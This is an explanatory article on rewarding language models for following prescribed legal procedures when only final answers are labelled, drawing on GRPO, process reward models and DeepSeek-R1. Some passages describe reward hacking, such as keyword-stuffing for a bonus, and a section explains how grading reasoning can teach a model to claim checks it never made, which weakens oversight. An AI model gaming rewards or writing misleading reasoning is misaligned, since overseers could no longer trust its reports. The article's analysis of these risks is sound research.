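# Rewarding language models for following a required procedure when no reasoning steps are labelled

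## What is being rewarded, and which labels are missing

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning scores the text that an already trained language model produces and adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. The score is easy to compute when the training data includes a correct final answer to compare against. But some tasks, such as calculating damages in court or choosing a treatment under a clinical guideline, also require following a prescribed procedure, and their training data usually has no labels for the individual steps. Researchers disagree about what the reward should depend on in that case.

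### One sum, two responses

In one example, two parties have a traffic accident in China. The party with primary responsibility has liability insurance, and the party with secondary responsibility has an operating loss of 5,275.6 yuan. The question is how much the first party must pay. The case comes from *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, in which Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) rewarded a small model for naming legally required elements.

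Chinese law sets the order for working out compensation after a traffic accident. Under Article 76 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Road Traffic Safety* (China Daily, 2015), the insurer pays first, up to the limit of the compulsory third-party policy. The parties pay only what that policy doesn't cover, and if both vehicles are motor vehicles and both sides are at fault, they share it in proportion to fault. Every owner or manager of a motor vehicle must buy this policy, which compensates victims other than the insured and the people inside the vehicle (LexisNexis, *Regulations on the Compulsory Insurance for Liability for Traffic Accidents*). A lawful answer takes three steps: determining liability, establishing what the insurance covers, and calculating the sum.

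Zhang and colleagues print responses from four models. Their own model's response assigns primary and secondary responsibility, notes the liability insurance, puts the liable party's share at 70% and calculates 5,275.6 × 70% = 3,692.92 yuan. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger general-purpose reasoning model, repeatedly reconsiders the relevant regulations and reaches the same amount by the same multiplication. Its printed response contains no insurance step, but the excerpt has many cuts, so the full response may have had one. The other two responses, from models specialised in law, end in wrong amounts, 3,621.4 and 5,285.7 yuan.

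The first two responses are equal in accuracy, which is whether the final sum matches the reference answer. They differ in procedural compliance, which means carrying out the steps a rule or guideline prescribes, whether or not those steps change the final answer.

The omission matters even when the sum is right, because 70% of the whole loss is the correct figure only if the compulsory policy pays nothing towards it. Had that policy paid 2,000 yuan (a made-up figure), the liable party would owe 70% of the remaining 3,275.6, or 2,292.92. A reader of the second response cannot tell whether the model ruled out such a payment or skipped that step. The first response is not much better here, because it mentions the insurance without carrying out the step and still takes 70% of the full loss.

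In another claim from the same dataset, the insurance step does change the sum. A driver hits a pedestrian, who has nine items of loss totalling 88,925.70 yuan, and the question is how much the pedestrian should get under the compulsory policy. The reference answer is 50,621.20. To reach it, one caps the medical, hospital-meal, nutrition and future-treatment costs (46,404.50 in all) at the policy's limit of 10,000, adds lost wages, nursing, disability compensation and mental distress, and leaves out the appraisal fee. A response that left out the cap would be more than 36,000 yuan too high. An outcome reward, a score that depends only on the final answer, would be lower for that response, but it would be identical for the two responses with the sum of 3,692.92.

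### From a sampled response to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. A round of reinforcement learning starts with a prompt, which here gives the facts of the claim. The model samples a response, and a reward function assigns it a number. An update to the model's parameters then makes the tokens in high-reward responses more probable and those in low-reward responses less probable. The next round uses the updated model.

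*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts response-level training of this kind with instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model token by token to reproduce example text. The difference matters when steps lack labels, because fine-tuning needs somebody to write out complete solutions that follow the procedure, while reinforcement learning can begin with a reference sum and a way to compare it with the model's.

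The reward in that case is sparse: a single score, given once, at the end of the generated sequence. Say it is 1 for the right sum and 0 for a wrong one. A reward of 1 means little until one knows what the model usually gets, so the algorithm needs a baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, trains a separate value function to estimate one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and takes their average reward as the baseline instead. How much better a response scored than the baseline is its advantage, and the advantage sets the direction and size of the update. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives the formula as

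$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(\{r_1, \ldots, r_G\})}{\operatorname{std}(\{r_1, \ldots, r_G\})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses in the group and $t$ is the position of a token within the response. The index $t$ appears on the left and nowhere on the right. Every token of a response gets the same advantage, and *AgentMath* (2025) simply drops the token index and writes one advantage per response.

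Suppose a single model had produced the four printed responses to the first claim as one group. Their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Every token in the two correct responses gets an advantage of +1, whether or not the response includes an insurance step, and every token in the two wrong responses gets −1. One of the wrong responses correctly identified the party with primary responsibility before getting the multiplication wrong, and the tokens in that correct passage also get −1.

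Token probabilities can change by different amounts even when every token has the same advantage. GRPO multiplies the advantage by a ratio, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it, and clips this ratio to a band around 1 to limit the update. But neither the ratio nor the clipping provides any information about which sentence contained the legal analysis.

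Over many samples, this crude credit can still reward the right step. If responses that apply the 10,000-yuan cap get the pedestrian's sum right more often than responses that do not, the tokens that apply the cap will receive positive advantages on average. In the first claim, the insurance step does not change the sum, so including it gains no such advantage.

When all the responses in a group score alike, the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. *AgentMath* adds a small constant to the denominator, which avoids division by zero and leaves the advantages at zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which rewards correctness alone, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong response. Either way, once a model reliably gets the sum right, the reward on that prompt no longer changes its behaviour, including how it handles insurance.

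### Labels on answers, labels on steps

Outcome supervision gives feedback on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each reasoning step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a language task, grade-school mathematics. Its annotators read model-written solutions and marked the first step with a major mistake. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used step labels on a much larger scale, with 800,000 human labels across 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems. Each label rated a step as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step, and used that model to pick the best of many sampled solutions. They did not train the solution-writing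 model with reinforcement learning.

That is roughly eleven human judgments per solution. The outcome labels for the same problems needed no human, because a program can compare final answers. Lightman and colleagues saw "no simple way to automate process supervision", but later work found ways for some subjects. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists methods that obtain step labels from formal verification tools, from running code, or from searching over many continuations of a partial solution. The survey still describes human annotation as the high-fidelity source, though resource-intensive and limited in scale. Its medical example, MedS³, started from about 8,000 human-curated examples and expanded them automatically.

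Labels for individual reasoning steps are harder to get in law than in mathematics. The dataset behind the two claims has 2,965 training questions, each pairing the facts of a case with a sum of money. The language model GPT-4o extracted the questions from court documents, and reviewers with legal training checked them. The dataset has no step-level annotations, which would mark individual reasoning steps as correct or required. Zhang and colleagues explain that such annotation is slow and expensive because it takes careful work by legal professionals. It is also prone to inconsistency, because statutes leave room for interpretation and two competent lawyers may reach the same award by different reasoning.

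They argue the second point without measuring it, but measurements from easier subjects make it plausible. Uesato and colleagues, working with grade-school arithmetic problems, discarded about 20% of their labelled data because the annotators agreed too little or the problem itself was ambiguous. Even in their final evaluation, the share of one model's correct-answer solutions that contained a reasoning error was 7.9% if both raters had to find the error and 31.7% if one was enough.

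*PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models that search for documents before they answer, found that agreement on step labels was lowest for intermediate reasoning steps. Its audit measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 on steps that give an answer, 0.52 on search steps, and 0.12, barely above chance, on reasoning steps, where the question was whether a passage of reasoning added anything new and useful. The last figure is rough because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but it is the most relevant of the three to legal reasoning.

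Some of the disagreement comes from differing labelling conventions, not careless raters. In mathematical proofs, *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that lacks a justification as the error. ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors in solutions, tolerates an unjustified step if the solution remains valid without the justification. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference accounts for most of its verifier's shortfall on the benchmark, but has not tested this directly. The same difference affects the skipped insurance step. If the sum is correct without it, *LeanPRM*'s convention would record an error and ProcessBench's would not. Procedural rules in law exist largely to enforce the stricter convention.

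Omissions are a more basic problem, because a skipped step leaves no text to label. Uesato and colleagues defined a major mistake as a step that contains incorrect information or makes the correct solution unreachable unless it is undone. By that definition, every line of a response that never mentions insurance could pass. To label procedure, an annotator also needs a list of what the response should contain. Writing such a list takes much less work than labelling steps, since one list can serve every traffic claim, and this is a large part of why people try to reward procedure without step labels.

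### Four views of the reward

A procedural reward is any part of the reward that depends on the steps or elements of the response rather than on the final answer. Practitioners usually add it to the outcome reward.

A shaped reward is the task reward plus extra terms, called shaping terms, that guide learning. One example is a bonus for covering insurance, added to the point for the right sum. Unless a shaping term belongs to a special class called potential-based shaping, it can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

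Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises while what its designers cared about stays the same or gets worse. It can happen because a reward is, in Lambert's phrase, "at best a proxy objective." For example, a model that wrote "insurance" in every response but never checked a policy limit would still earn a full keyword bonus.

Researchers have taken four main approaches to rewarding models when only the final answers are labelled. The first rewards only the final answer and lets the model find its own steps. The second also uses only final-answer labels, but infers from them how much each step contributed, for instance by checking how often a partial solution leads to a correct result. The third rewards the presence of required elements, such as liability, insurance and calculation in a traffic claim, in addition to the correct sum. The fourth grades the content of the steps, using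 a list of weighted criteria, a second language model as judge, or a program, as in the step-level checks in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

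## The case for rewarding only the final answer

Supporters of outcome rewards argue that checking the final answer is enough. If a model samples many solutions and becomes more likely to repeat those that end in correct answers, they argue, it will find good steps by itself. They add that every extra reward term is another thing the designer can get wrong.

### DeepSeek-R1's reward

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, the large reasoning model whose printed answer to the operating-loss claim had no insurance step. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this model and a predecessor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a pre-trained model, without first showing it worked solutions. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and the reward for each response was the sum of two equally weighted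 parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether a mathematical answer matched the reference or code passed its test cases. The format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between a pair of tags.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although the reward did not depend on either habit.

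For reasoning tasks, Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models, which are networks trained to score either answers or steps. They had observed that these networks are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them also takes substantial computation and complicates the pipeline. Guo and colleagues also skipped worked solutions because they hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores.

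They did use reward models for general requests, where no rule can check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. They had found that training longer on those scores may lead to reward hacking.

These objections apply much more to learned scorers than to procedural rewards in general. A rule that checks a response for the 10,000-yuan cap needs no neural network and no retraining. The format reward is already a procedural reward, though a very weak one, because a model can put anything between the tags and still earn it.

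R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added a second reward for the form of the response when it trained DeepSeek-R1. This language-consistency reward is the number of words in the target language divided by all the words in the reasoning, and the researchers added it directly to the rest of the reward. They report that it caused a "slight degradation" in performance, but they kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. The leading example of outcome training therefore includes two rewards for form, and its designers accepted some loss of accuracy for one of them. A court that wants an insurance step in every judgment would be making a similar trade.

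Their results also show that a model can get hard answers right without reliably following instructions, which bears more directly on procedure. IFEval is a benchmark of explicit instructions that a program can check were followed. R1-Zero scored 77.9% in the mathematics competition but followed the instructions in only 46.6% of IFEval prompts. DeepSeek-R1 started from the same pre-trained model, but the researchers first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. An early version scored 71.7% on IFEval and only 59.0% in the competition, and they attribute the lower competition score to the small size of that example set. Further training brought the final model to 83.3% on IFEval and 79.8% in the competition. Their stage-by-stage comparison leaves out the pre-trained model, so nobody can tell from these figures whether outcome training hurt instruction-following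 or just failed to teach it.

### What totals can reveal about steps

DeepSeek's success leaves open whether step labels would have made training more efficient or more effective. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study this question mathematically in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* In their model, a response has $H$ steps, each with a true reward that depends on the current state and the action taken there. Process supervision gives the learner every step reward, while outcome supervision gives it only the sum of the rewards.

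The method reconstructs step rewards from their sums. It splits the dataset in half and uses one half to fit a reward function whose step values add up as closely as possible to the observed totals. It then uses that function to assign step rewards in the other half, where any algorithm designed for step-level data can be applied.

A made-up case shows why rewarding only the final answer can work. Suppose a response determines liability well or badly, reaches the same intermediate state either way, and then calculates well or badly. The total reward is 1.0 when both steps go well, 0.4 when only liability does, 0.6 when only the calculation does, and 0 when neither does. Determining liability well adds 0.4 whichever calculation follows, so nobody needs to label that step. The totals don't determine the exact value of each step, because adding 0.1 to the values for determining liability well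 and badly, and subtracting 0.1 from the corresponding calculation values, would leave every total unchanged. The ranking of responses would also stay the same.

The obvious worry is that errors cancel. A fitted function might overvalue one step by exactly as much as it undervalues the next, match every total in the data, and mislead the learner on new combinations. Jia and colleagues prove that this damage is limited. What follows a state does not depend on how the response got there, so if the errors before a frequently visited state varied much, the errors in the totals would vary too, and the fitting would have reduced them. Their theorem states, with high probability,

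$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D|}}$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, a rule for choosing the next step. The left side is the gap between the policy's expected total reward under the reconstructed rewards and under the true ones. On the right, $|\mathcal D|$ is the number of responses in the data, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The symbol $\lesssim$ means the inequality holds up to a constant factor.

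The assumption is in $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$, which measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the policy $\pi$ takes an action in a state to how often the data-collecting policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ took it there. If a newly trained model applies the policy cap in 60% of its responses and the old model did so in 6%, the ratio for that step is 10. If the old model never applied the cap, the ratio is infinite and nothing is guaranteed.

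Earlier analyses of outcome supervision needed coverage of whole responses, where the ratios for individual steps multiply. A policy that is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 particular steps is about a million times as likely to produce the full sequence. The step-level ratio can stay at 2 if different responses keep passing through the same states. Needing only step-level coverage lets Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, "up to polynomial factors in horizon."

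That qualification could make a large difference in practice. Solving the inequality for $|\mathcal D|$ gives a number of responses that grows with $H^3$, where $H$ is the horizon, or number of steps. Ten times as many steps would then require a thousand times as many responses. This is an upper bound, so fewer responses may be needed, and the paper leaves the removal of such factors to further research. Cubic growth is mild compared with the exponential growth that people had feared, but it could still determine whether outcome labels suffice for a project with a few thousand legal questions.

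The coverage assumption is also hard to meet for language models. If each token is an action, the state is all the text so far, and two responses that diverge never return to a common state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a related training method, that step-level coverage then essentially reduces to whole-response coverage, so the ratios multiply again. The theorem is more useful if a partial response can be summarised more coarsely, for example as "liability settled, policy limit checked", and the summary contains everything that matters for the rest of the response.

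Their guarantee also covers only offline data, a fixed collection of responses, whereas GRPO samples new responses from the model as it changes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that collect their own data. It gives an algorithm that needs only whole-response rewards, but it also constructs a problem that existing methods solve efficiently with feedback at every step and that is hard with feedback only on the outcome. The two kinds of feedback are therefore not equivalent in general for online learners, and whether outcome rewards are enough for a legal calculation depends on which kind of problem it resembles.

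For procedural compliance, though, the definition of the outcome matters more than any of these conditions. In the theorem, the total includes the true value of every step, so if the insurance step has value, a response that skips it must get a lower total. A program that only compares the final sum with 3,692.92 yuan doesn't provide such a total, so no amount of data would let the method recover a value for the step. The theorem would apply if someone graded each response as a whole, including the procedure, but the reward would then no longer depend on the final answer alone. Such grading would take less work than labelling each step, and it is perhaps the most useful idea here for legal tasks.

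Jia and colleagues also show that outcome labels can supply a safe score for each step if a designer wants one. The score is how much the step raises the expected final reward under some fixed policy. Maximising it leads to the same best policy as maximising the final reward. They also construct a case in which a learner that uses the expected final reward itself as the step score falls short of the maximum total reward by at least a third.

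### Credit for a shared opening

GRPO's formula gives every token in a response the same advantage. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that the method assigns credit less crudely than this suggests, because responses in a group often begin with the same words.

In a made-up example, a model writes six responses to the pedestrian's claim. Three of them open with the same sentence, which caps the medical costs at 10,000 yuan, and then diverge. Two of those three reach the right sum, and one makes an addition error. The other three open in different ways, and one of them is right. Three rewards are 1 and three are 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and each response has an advantage of +1 if it is right or −1 if it is wrong.

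Each token in the shared sentence follows the same text in all three responses, so the model has one probability for it, and all three responses affect that probability. Their advantages are +1, +1 and −1, which sum to +1, or one third per response. Treating the sentence as a step with its own reward gives the same figure, because two thirds of the responses that begin with it are right, and (2/3 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1/3. After the responses diverge, each token gets only its own response's advantage.

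If two of the three responses also share their next sentence, that sentence gets a separate score, the average reward of those two. The group forms a tree, and each branch's score is the success rate of the responses that pass through it. This score is a Monte Carlo estimate (an average over random samples) of how likely each partial response is to succeed. Sullivan and Koller prove that the ordinary GRPO objective equals one that uses these branch scores, provided that the loss averages over all tokens in the group and the algorithm makes only one update per batch, so that clipping has no effect.

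The proof shows that the unmodified algorithm's update already contains step-level information. The amount depends on how far the responses overlap. If every response in a group begins differently, each branch contains one response and the hidden process reward model reduces to an ordinary outcome reward. In a training run on mathematics problems with groups of six responses, this happened in only 12 of 6,700 groups. With groups of 36, it happened in none of 1,100.

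However, those counts include groups with little overlap, since a group qualifies if two responses share a few opening words that the others lack. The proportion of tokens inside shared openings matters more, and Sullivan and Koller found that it rose sharply as accuracy on held-out problems levelled off. The overlap is therefore greatest late in training, when the model's behaviour has settled and it has less left to learn.

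The overlap must also be verbatim. "The insurer pays first" and "First, the insurer pays" have no overlap because their first words differ, although a lawyer would call them the same step. If two responses phrase the liability analysis differently, an identical insurance sentence after it gets no shared score. Because legal points can be phrased in many ways, most of a long response probably comes after the last shared token.

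Even with perfect overlap, GRPO would credit a step only for its effect on the final amount, which can penalize a required procedure. In the operating-loss claim, direct multiplication gives the right amount. Suppose three of six responses multiply at once and are all correct. The other three open with the required insurance analysis, which gives them more chances to go wrong, and only one is correct. The mean reward is 0.67 and the insurance opening averages 0.33, so its advantage is about −0.71 and GRPO would make the required step less likely.

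Sullivan and Koller identify a related flaw in ordinary training. An opening that usually leads to failure gets a negative score even if the best response in the group begins with it, and the push against it grows with the number of responses that share it. They showed this with a small language model that made four left-or-right choices. One path received a reward of 1, every other path with the same first move received −1, and the rest received 0.7. Under GRPO, the model found the best path early on, but never took it in the last 50 training steps. When the researchers divided each token's contribution by the number of responses sharing it, the best path made up 75% of samples.

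On real mathematics problems, the same correction raised average accuracy in three of four comparisons, in one case from 48.4% to 55.8%, and lowered it slightly in the fourth. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on a single dataset. The result is still encouraging for the case against step labels, because it suggests that some of the weakness of outcome rewards comes from how the algorithm uses them.

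### Process rewards that did not work

In an appendix to *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) describe reward designs they gave up on, which researchers rarely publish. They trained three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two kinds of artificial problem. In one, the model gets a list of relations between the prices of restaurant dishes and must find one price by solving a chain of equations. In the other, it must decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules. The researchers made about half the problems of each kind unanswerable by removing or altering a necessary link. The right response to an unanswerable price problem is "Unknown".

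Liu and colleagues tried splitting the reasoning into steps at sentence boundaries, at line breaks, and at explicit tags that the model had to write. They tried giving the outcome reward only to the answer tokens and a separate process reward to the reasoning, as well as weighted mixtures of the two. The process scores came from a language model acting as judge, from rules that compared intermediate values with the correct ones, or from heuristics based on the model's uncertainty about its next token. None of these attempts gave a meaningful learning signal on any model or dataset. They add that the signals that did look plausible were specific to one task and differed greatly between algebra and logic.

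The failure of the value-matching rule is the most striking because these problems are artificial, so the correct intermediate values are known exactly. Legal steps are harder to label because people disagree about them. If process rewards fail on the artificial problems, they seem unlikely to work in a traffic claim.

But the appendix gives no figures, so readers can't tell how close any design came or how carefully the researchers tuned it. Outcome rewards also did poorly on these problems. On the price problems, plain GRPO drove all three models to answer "Unknown" every time, which is correct only for the unanswerable questions. Once a model does that, all its responses to a question get the same score, so the advantages are zero. On the logic problems, plain GRPO reached 50%, 61% and 78% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

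Getting some correct responses into the group helped. Liu and colleagues inserted a full correct derivation alongside the model's own attempts, which raised accuracy on the price problems to between 61% and 99%. That method needs a worked solution for every question, which legal datasets lack. Starting with easier problems also helped, and it requires only answers. A model with 3 billion parameters that was first trained with GRPO on price problems with five variables later solved 94% of those with fifteen, and a model with 1.7 billion solved 97%. The smallest model still failed, and so did the largest when the easier problems had eight variables.

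Choosing better questions gave the models successes to learn from, which they had lacked, without any step labels. This result is better evidence for outcome rewards than the list of failures. It is weaker evidence about whether models follow a required procedure, because Liu and colleagues judged every method by final-answer accuracy. A process reward that made a model write out each required step without improving its answers would have counted as a failure in their experiments, even though a court might consider it a success.

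### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

The arguments so far are about what works. Another argument for keeping procedural rewards away from a model's reasoning would hold even if such rewards improved the model's score on every benchmark.

Reasoning models write a long working text before their answer, and the people or programs that oversee them can read it to find out how the model reached that answer. The text is useful for this as long as the model writes it to solve the problem. If training rewards reasoning that appears to check the insurance policy, an overseer who later reads "I have checked the policy limit" learns little, because training would have encouraged the model to write that sentence whether or not it used the limit in the calculation. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that training pressure on reasoning text can make it less revealing.

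Deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published in December 2024 for teaching models its safety policies, uses examples to teach the procedure and rewards only the answer. The model first learns from example responses whose reasoning recalls the relevant policy and applies it. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge scores the model's answers against the policy without seeing the reasoning. Someone has to produce the examples, which for legal tasks brings back part of the cost that outcome rewards were supposed to avoid.

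DeepSeek was less strict about scoring only the final answer. For helpfulness, Guo and colleagues scored only the final summary that the user reads, partly to minimise interference with the model's reasoning. For harmlessness, they scored the whole response, including the reasoning, because harmful content can appear anywhere in it.

DeepSeek's language-mixing problem is also an objection to the case for rewarding only the final answer. Nobody had graded the content of R1-Zero's reasoning, yet it still drifted towards text that people found hard to read, and an overseer gains little from honest reasoning that nobody can follow. The language-consistency reward fixed this by acting on the reasoning. But that reward is only a ratio of word counts, so unlike a reward for mentioning the policy limit, it gives a model no incentive to claim checks that it has not made. Rewarding the language of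 the reasoning therefore seems much less dangerous than rewarding its content, though DeepSeek's experiments did not test this.

### Grading only the written justification

One compromise is to grade the justification that accompanies the answer but not the private reasoning. This suits law well because courts and parties rely on the stated reasons for an award, so the insurance step has to appear in the justification.

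Depending on the algorithm, the reward may still shape the model's private reasoning. Suppose a model writes four responses to the operating-loss claim, all with the right sum, and two of the written justifications cover insurance. The judge sees only the written justification. Each response earns 1 for the sum, plus 0.5 if its justification covers insurance, so the mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25.

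| Private reasoning checks the policy | Justification covers insurance | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.5 | +1 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 | +1 |
| Yes | No | 1.0 | −1 |
| No | No | 1.0 | −1 |

GRPO applies each advantage to every token of the response, so the judge's score affects the private reasoning even though the judge never sees it. In the third row, the model checked the policy but didn't write it down, and the update makes that check less likely. In the second row, the update reinforces reasoning in which the model never checked the policy. Over many samples, the updates may still favour real checks if checking privately makes the model more likely to mention insurance in its final answer.

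A designer could apply the bonus only to the tokens of the justification. The private reasoning would then get credit only for the final sum, which in this insurance claim is the same with or without the check. The model could learn to write a correct-looking justification after reasoning that ignored the policy. The bonus might still have some influence on the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both texts.

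The compromise still lets an overseer compare the justification with the private reasoning, a comparison that grading the reasoning would put at risk. If the justification describes a check of the policy limit and the private reasoning contains no trace of one, the overseer has reason to look more closely, though not proof that the model skipped the check. The comparison stays useful only if its result does not affect the reward, because a developer who penalises mismatches during training is grading the private reasoning again.

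## Inferring the value of each step from final answers

A designer who has only final-answer labels can still give different steps different credit. If writing a step raises the chance of a correct answer, the size of the increase can serve as the step's reward, and no lawyer has to read the step. GRPO does a rough version of this wherever sampled responses share an opening. Researchers have also built methods specifically for this. Some finish a response many times from different points, some split a whole-response score into parts, and others track how probable the correct answer becomes as the reasoning proceeds.

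### Finishing a response many times

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a reasoning step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They cut a solution off after the step, had a language model finish it eight times, and compared the eight answers with the reference answer. The soft estimate is the share of the eight answers that are correct, and the hard estimate is 1 if at least one is correct and 0 otherwise. They labelled about 440,000 solutions to mathematics problems this way, trained a process reward model on the hard estimates, and used its scores as rewards after each step. Training with these rewards raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 28.6% to 33.0%. Using rewards from a model that scored only whole solutions raised it to 31.3%.

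These scores describe how promising a response is after a step, which is different from how much the step improved it. Once a response is almost sure to succeed, a filler sentence scores as highly as the insight before it. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, credited the change instead:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

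Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written before step $t$, each $\eta_k$ is a fresh continuation from that point by the model in training, and $R$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The default $K$ is 9. In the pedestrian's claim, suppose 2 of 8 continuations reach the correct answer of 50,621.20 yuan when they start just before the sentence that caps the medical costs, and 7 of 8 reach it when they start just after. The sentence then gets 7/8 − 2/8 = 5/8, even if the original response later contains an addition error.

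The sampled estimates replace the value function that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how often that value function could pick the best of five possible next steps, and for most of training it did little better than chance. Sampling was much more reliable, but it made each training iteration take up to five times as long for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and up to twice as long for one with 7 billion. Both models still matched PPO's best accuracy sooner because they learned more from each iteration. The smaller model needed about a third of the time PPO took, and the larger one about two thirds.

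Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, considered VinePPO impractical for models that reason at length. They reduced the computation by scoring longer segments and reusing the continuations as training data. In their tree version, the model writes six openings, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, producing 216 complete responses to one question. A segment's value is the average success of all the responses that branch off from it, and its advantage is that value minus the average value of the segments that start from the same point.

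On 500 MATH problems with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 73.6% after this training and 62.0% after GRPO. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the gap was less than one point. Guo, Xu and colleagues suggest that finer credit leads the model to correct answers more directly, which would explain why it helps most when the token limit is low. A more direct route to the sum could be a drawback in law, since it may leave out steps that a court requires.

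Part of the improvement may also come from updating only improbable tokens rather than from valuing steps. On grade-school problems, GRPO's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 53.6% when the researchers updated only tokens to which the model had assigned a low probability. Segment credit with the same restriction reached 56.7%. The segments end after a fixed number of tokens, or of improbable tokens, rather than where a step in the argument ends, so one segment can contain the end of a liability finding and the start of the insurance analysis.

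### Splitting a whole-response score into steps

Labelling ten steps with eight continuations each takes 80 extra responses per solution. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoided these by choosing a particular form for the reward model. They start with two copies of a language model. One copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed. The other, $\pi_\theta$, learns to distinguish correct responses from wrong ones, and the score of a response $y$ is

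$$r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. A response scores highly if the trained copy finds it more probable than the fixed copy does. Training raises the scores of correct responses and lowers those of wrong ones, so it needs only final-answer labels.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and a logarithm turns that product into a sum:

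$$r_\theta(y) = \sum_{i} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

A step's reward is the part of this sum that covers the step's own tokens. Suppose the trained copy assigns the sentence about the 10,000-yuan cap four times the probability that the fixed copy does. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the sentence's reward is 0.05 × ln 4, or about 0.07.

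Any sum can be cut into pieces, so something more has to make the pieces meaningful. Call the running total after $t$ tokens $q_t$, and imagine that the fixed copy finishes the response from there in every possible way. Averaging over those endings gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid y_{\le t})}\!\left[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid y_{\le t})}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}$$

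because the fixed copy's probabilities for the endings cancel and the trained copy's probabilities for them add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ turns the right-hand side into $q_t$:

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid y_{\le t})}\!\left[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\right]$$

The running total $q_t$ is therefore a kind of average of the final scores that could still follow, with high scores counting for more than in a plain average. A step's reward is the change in $q_t$. Yuan and colleagues prove that $q_t$ always lies between the plain average and the maximum of those scores, which correspond to Math-Shepherd's soft and hard estimates.

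However, $q_t$ averages the reward model's own scores, which may not match whether the answers are right. The algebra holds for any two language models, even if the trained copy has learned nothing useful, so only experiments can show whether the step rewards are any good.

Yuan and colleagues trained their reward models on 33,000 mathematics questions with eight responses each, then used the step rewards to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three models. Average accuracy was 50.4% with their best training objective and 47.8% with their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd on the same data. Another objective used less computation and scored 48.4%, and Math-Shepherd needed 38.8 times as much computation as that objective. A third objective did worse than Math-Shepherd, at 45.7%, about the same as picking solutions by the starting model's own probabilities (45.8%). Adding Math-Shepherd's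 step labels did not improve accuracy further, although Yuan and colleagues warn that those labels were noisy.

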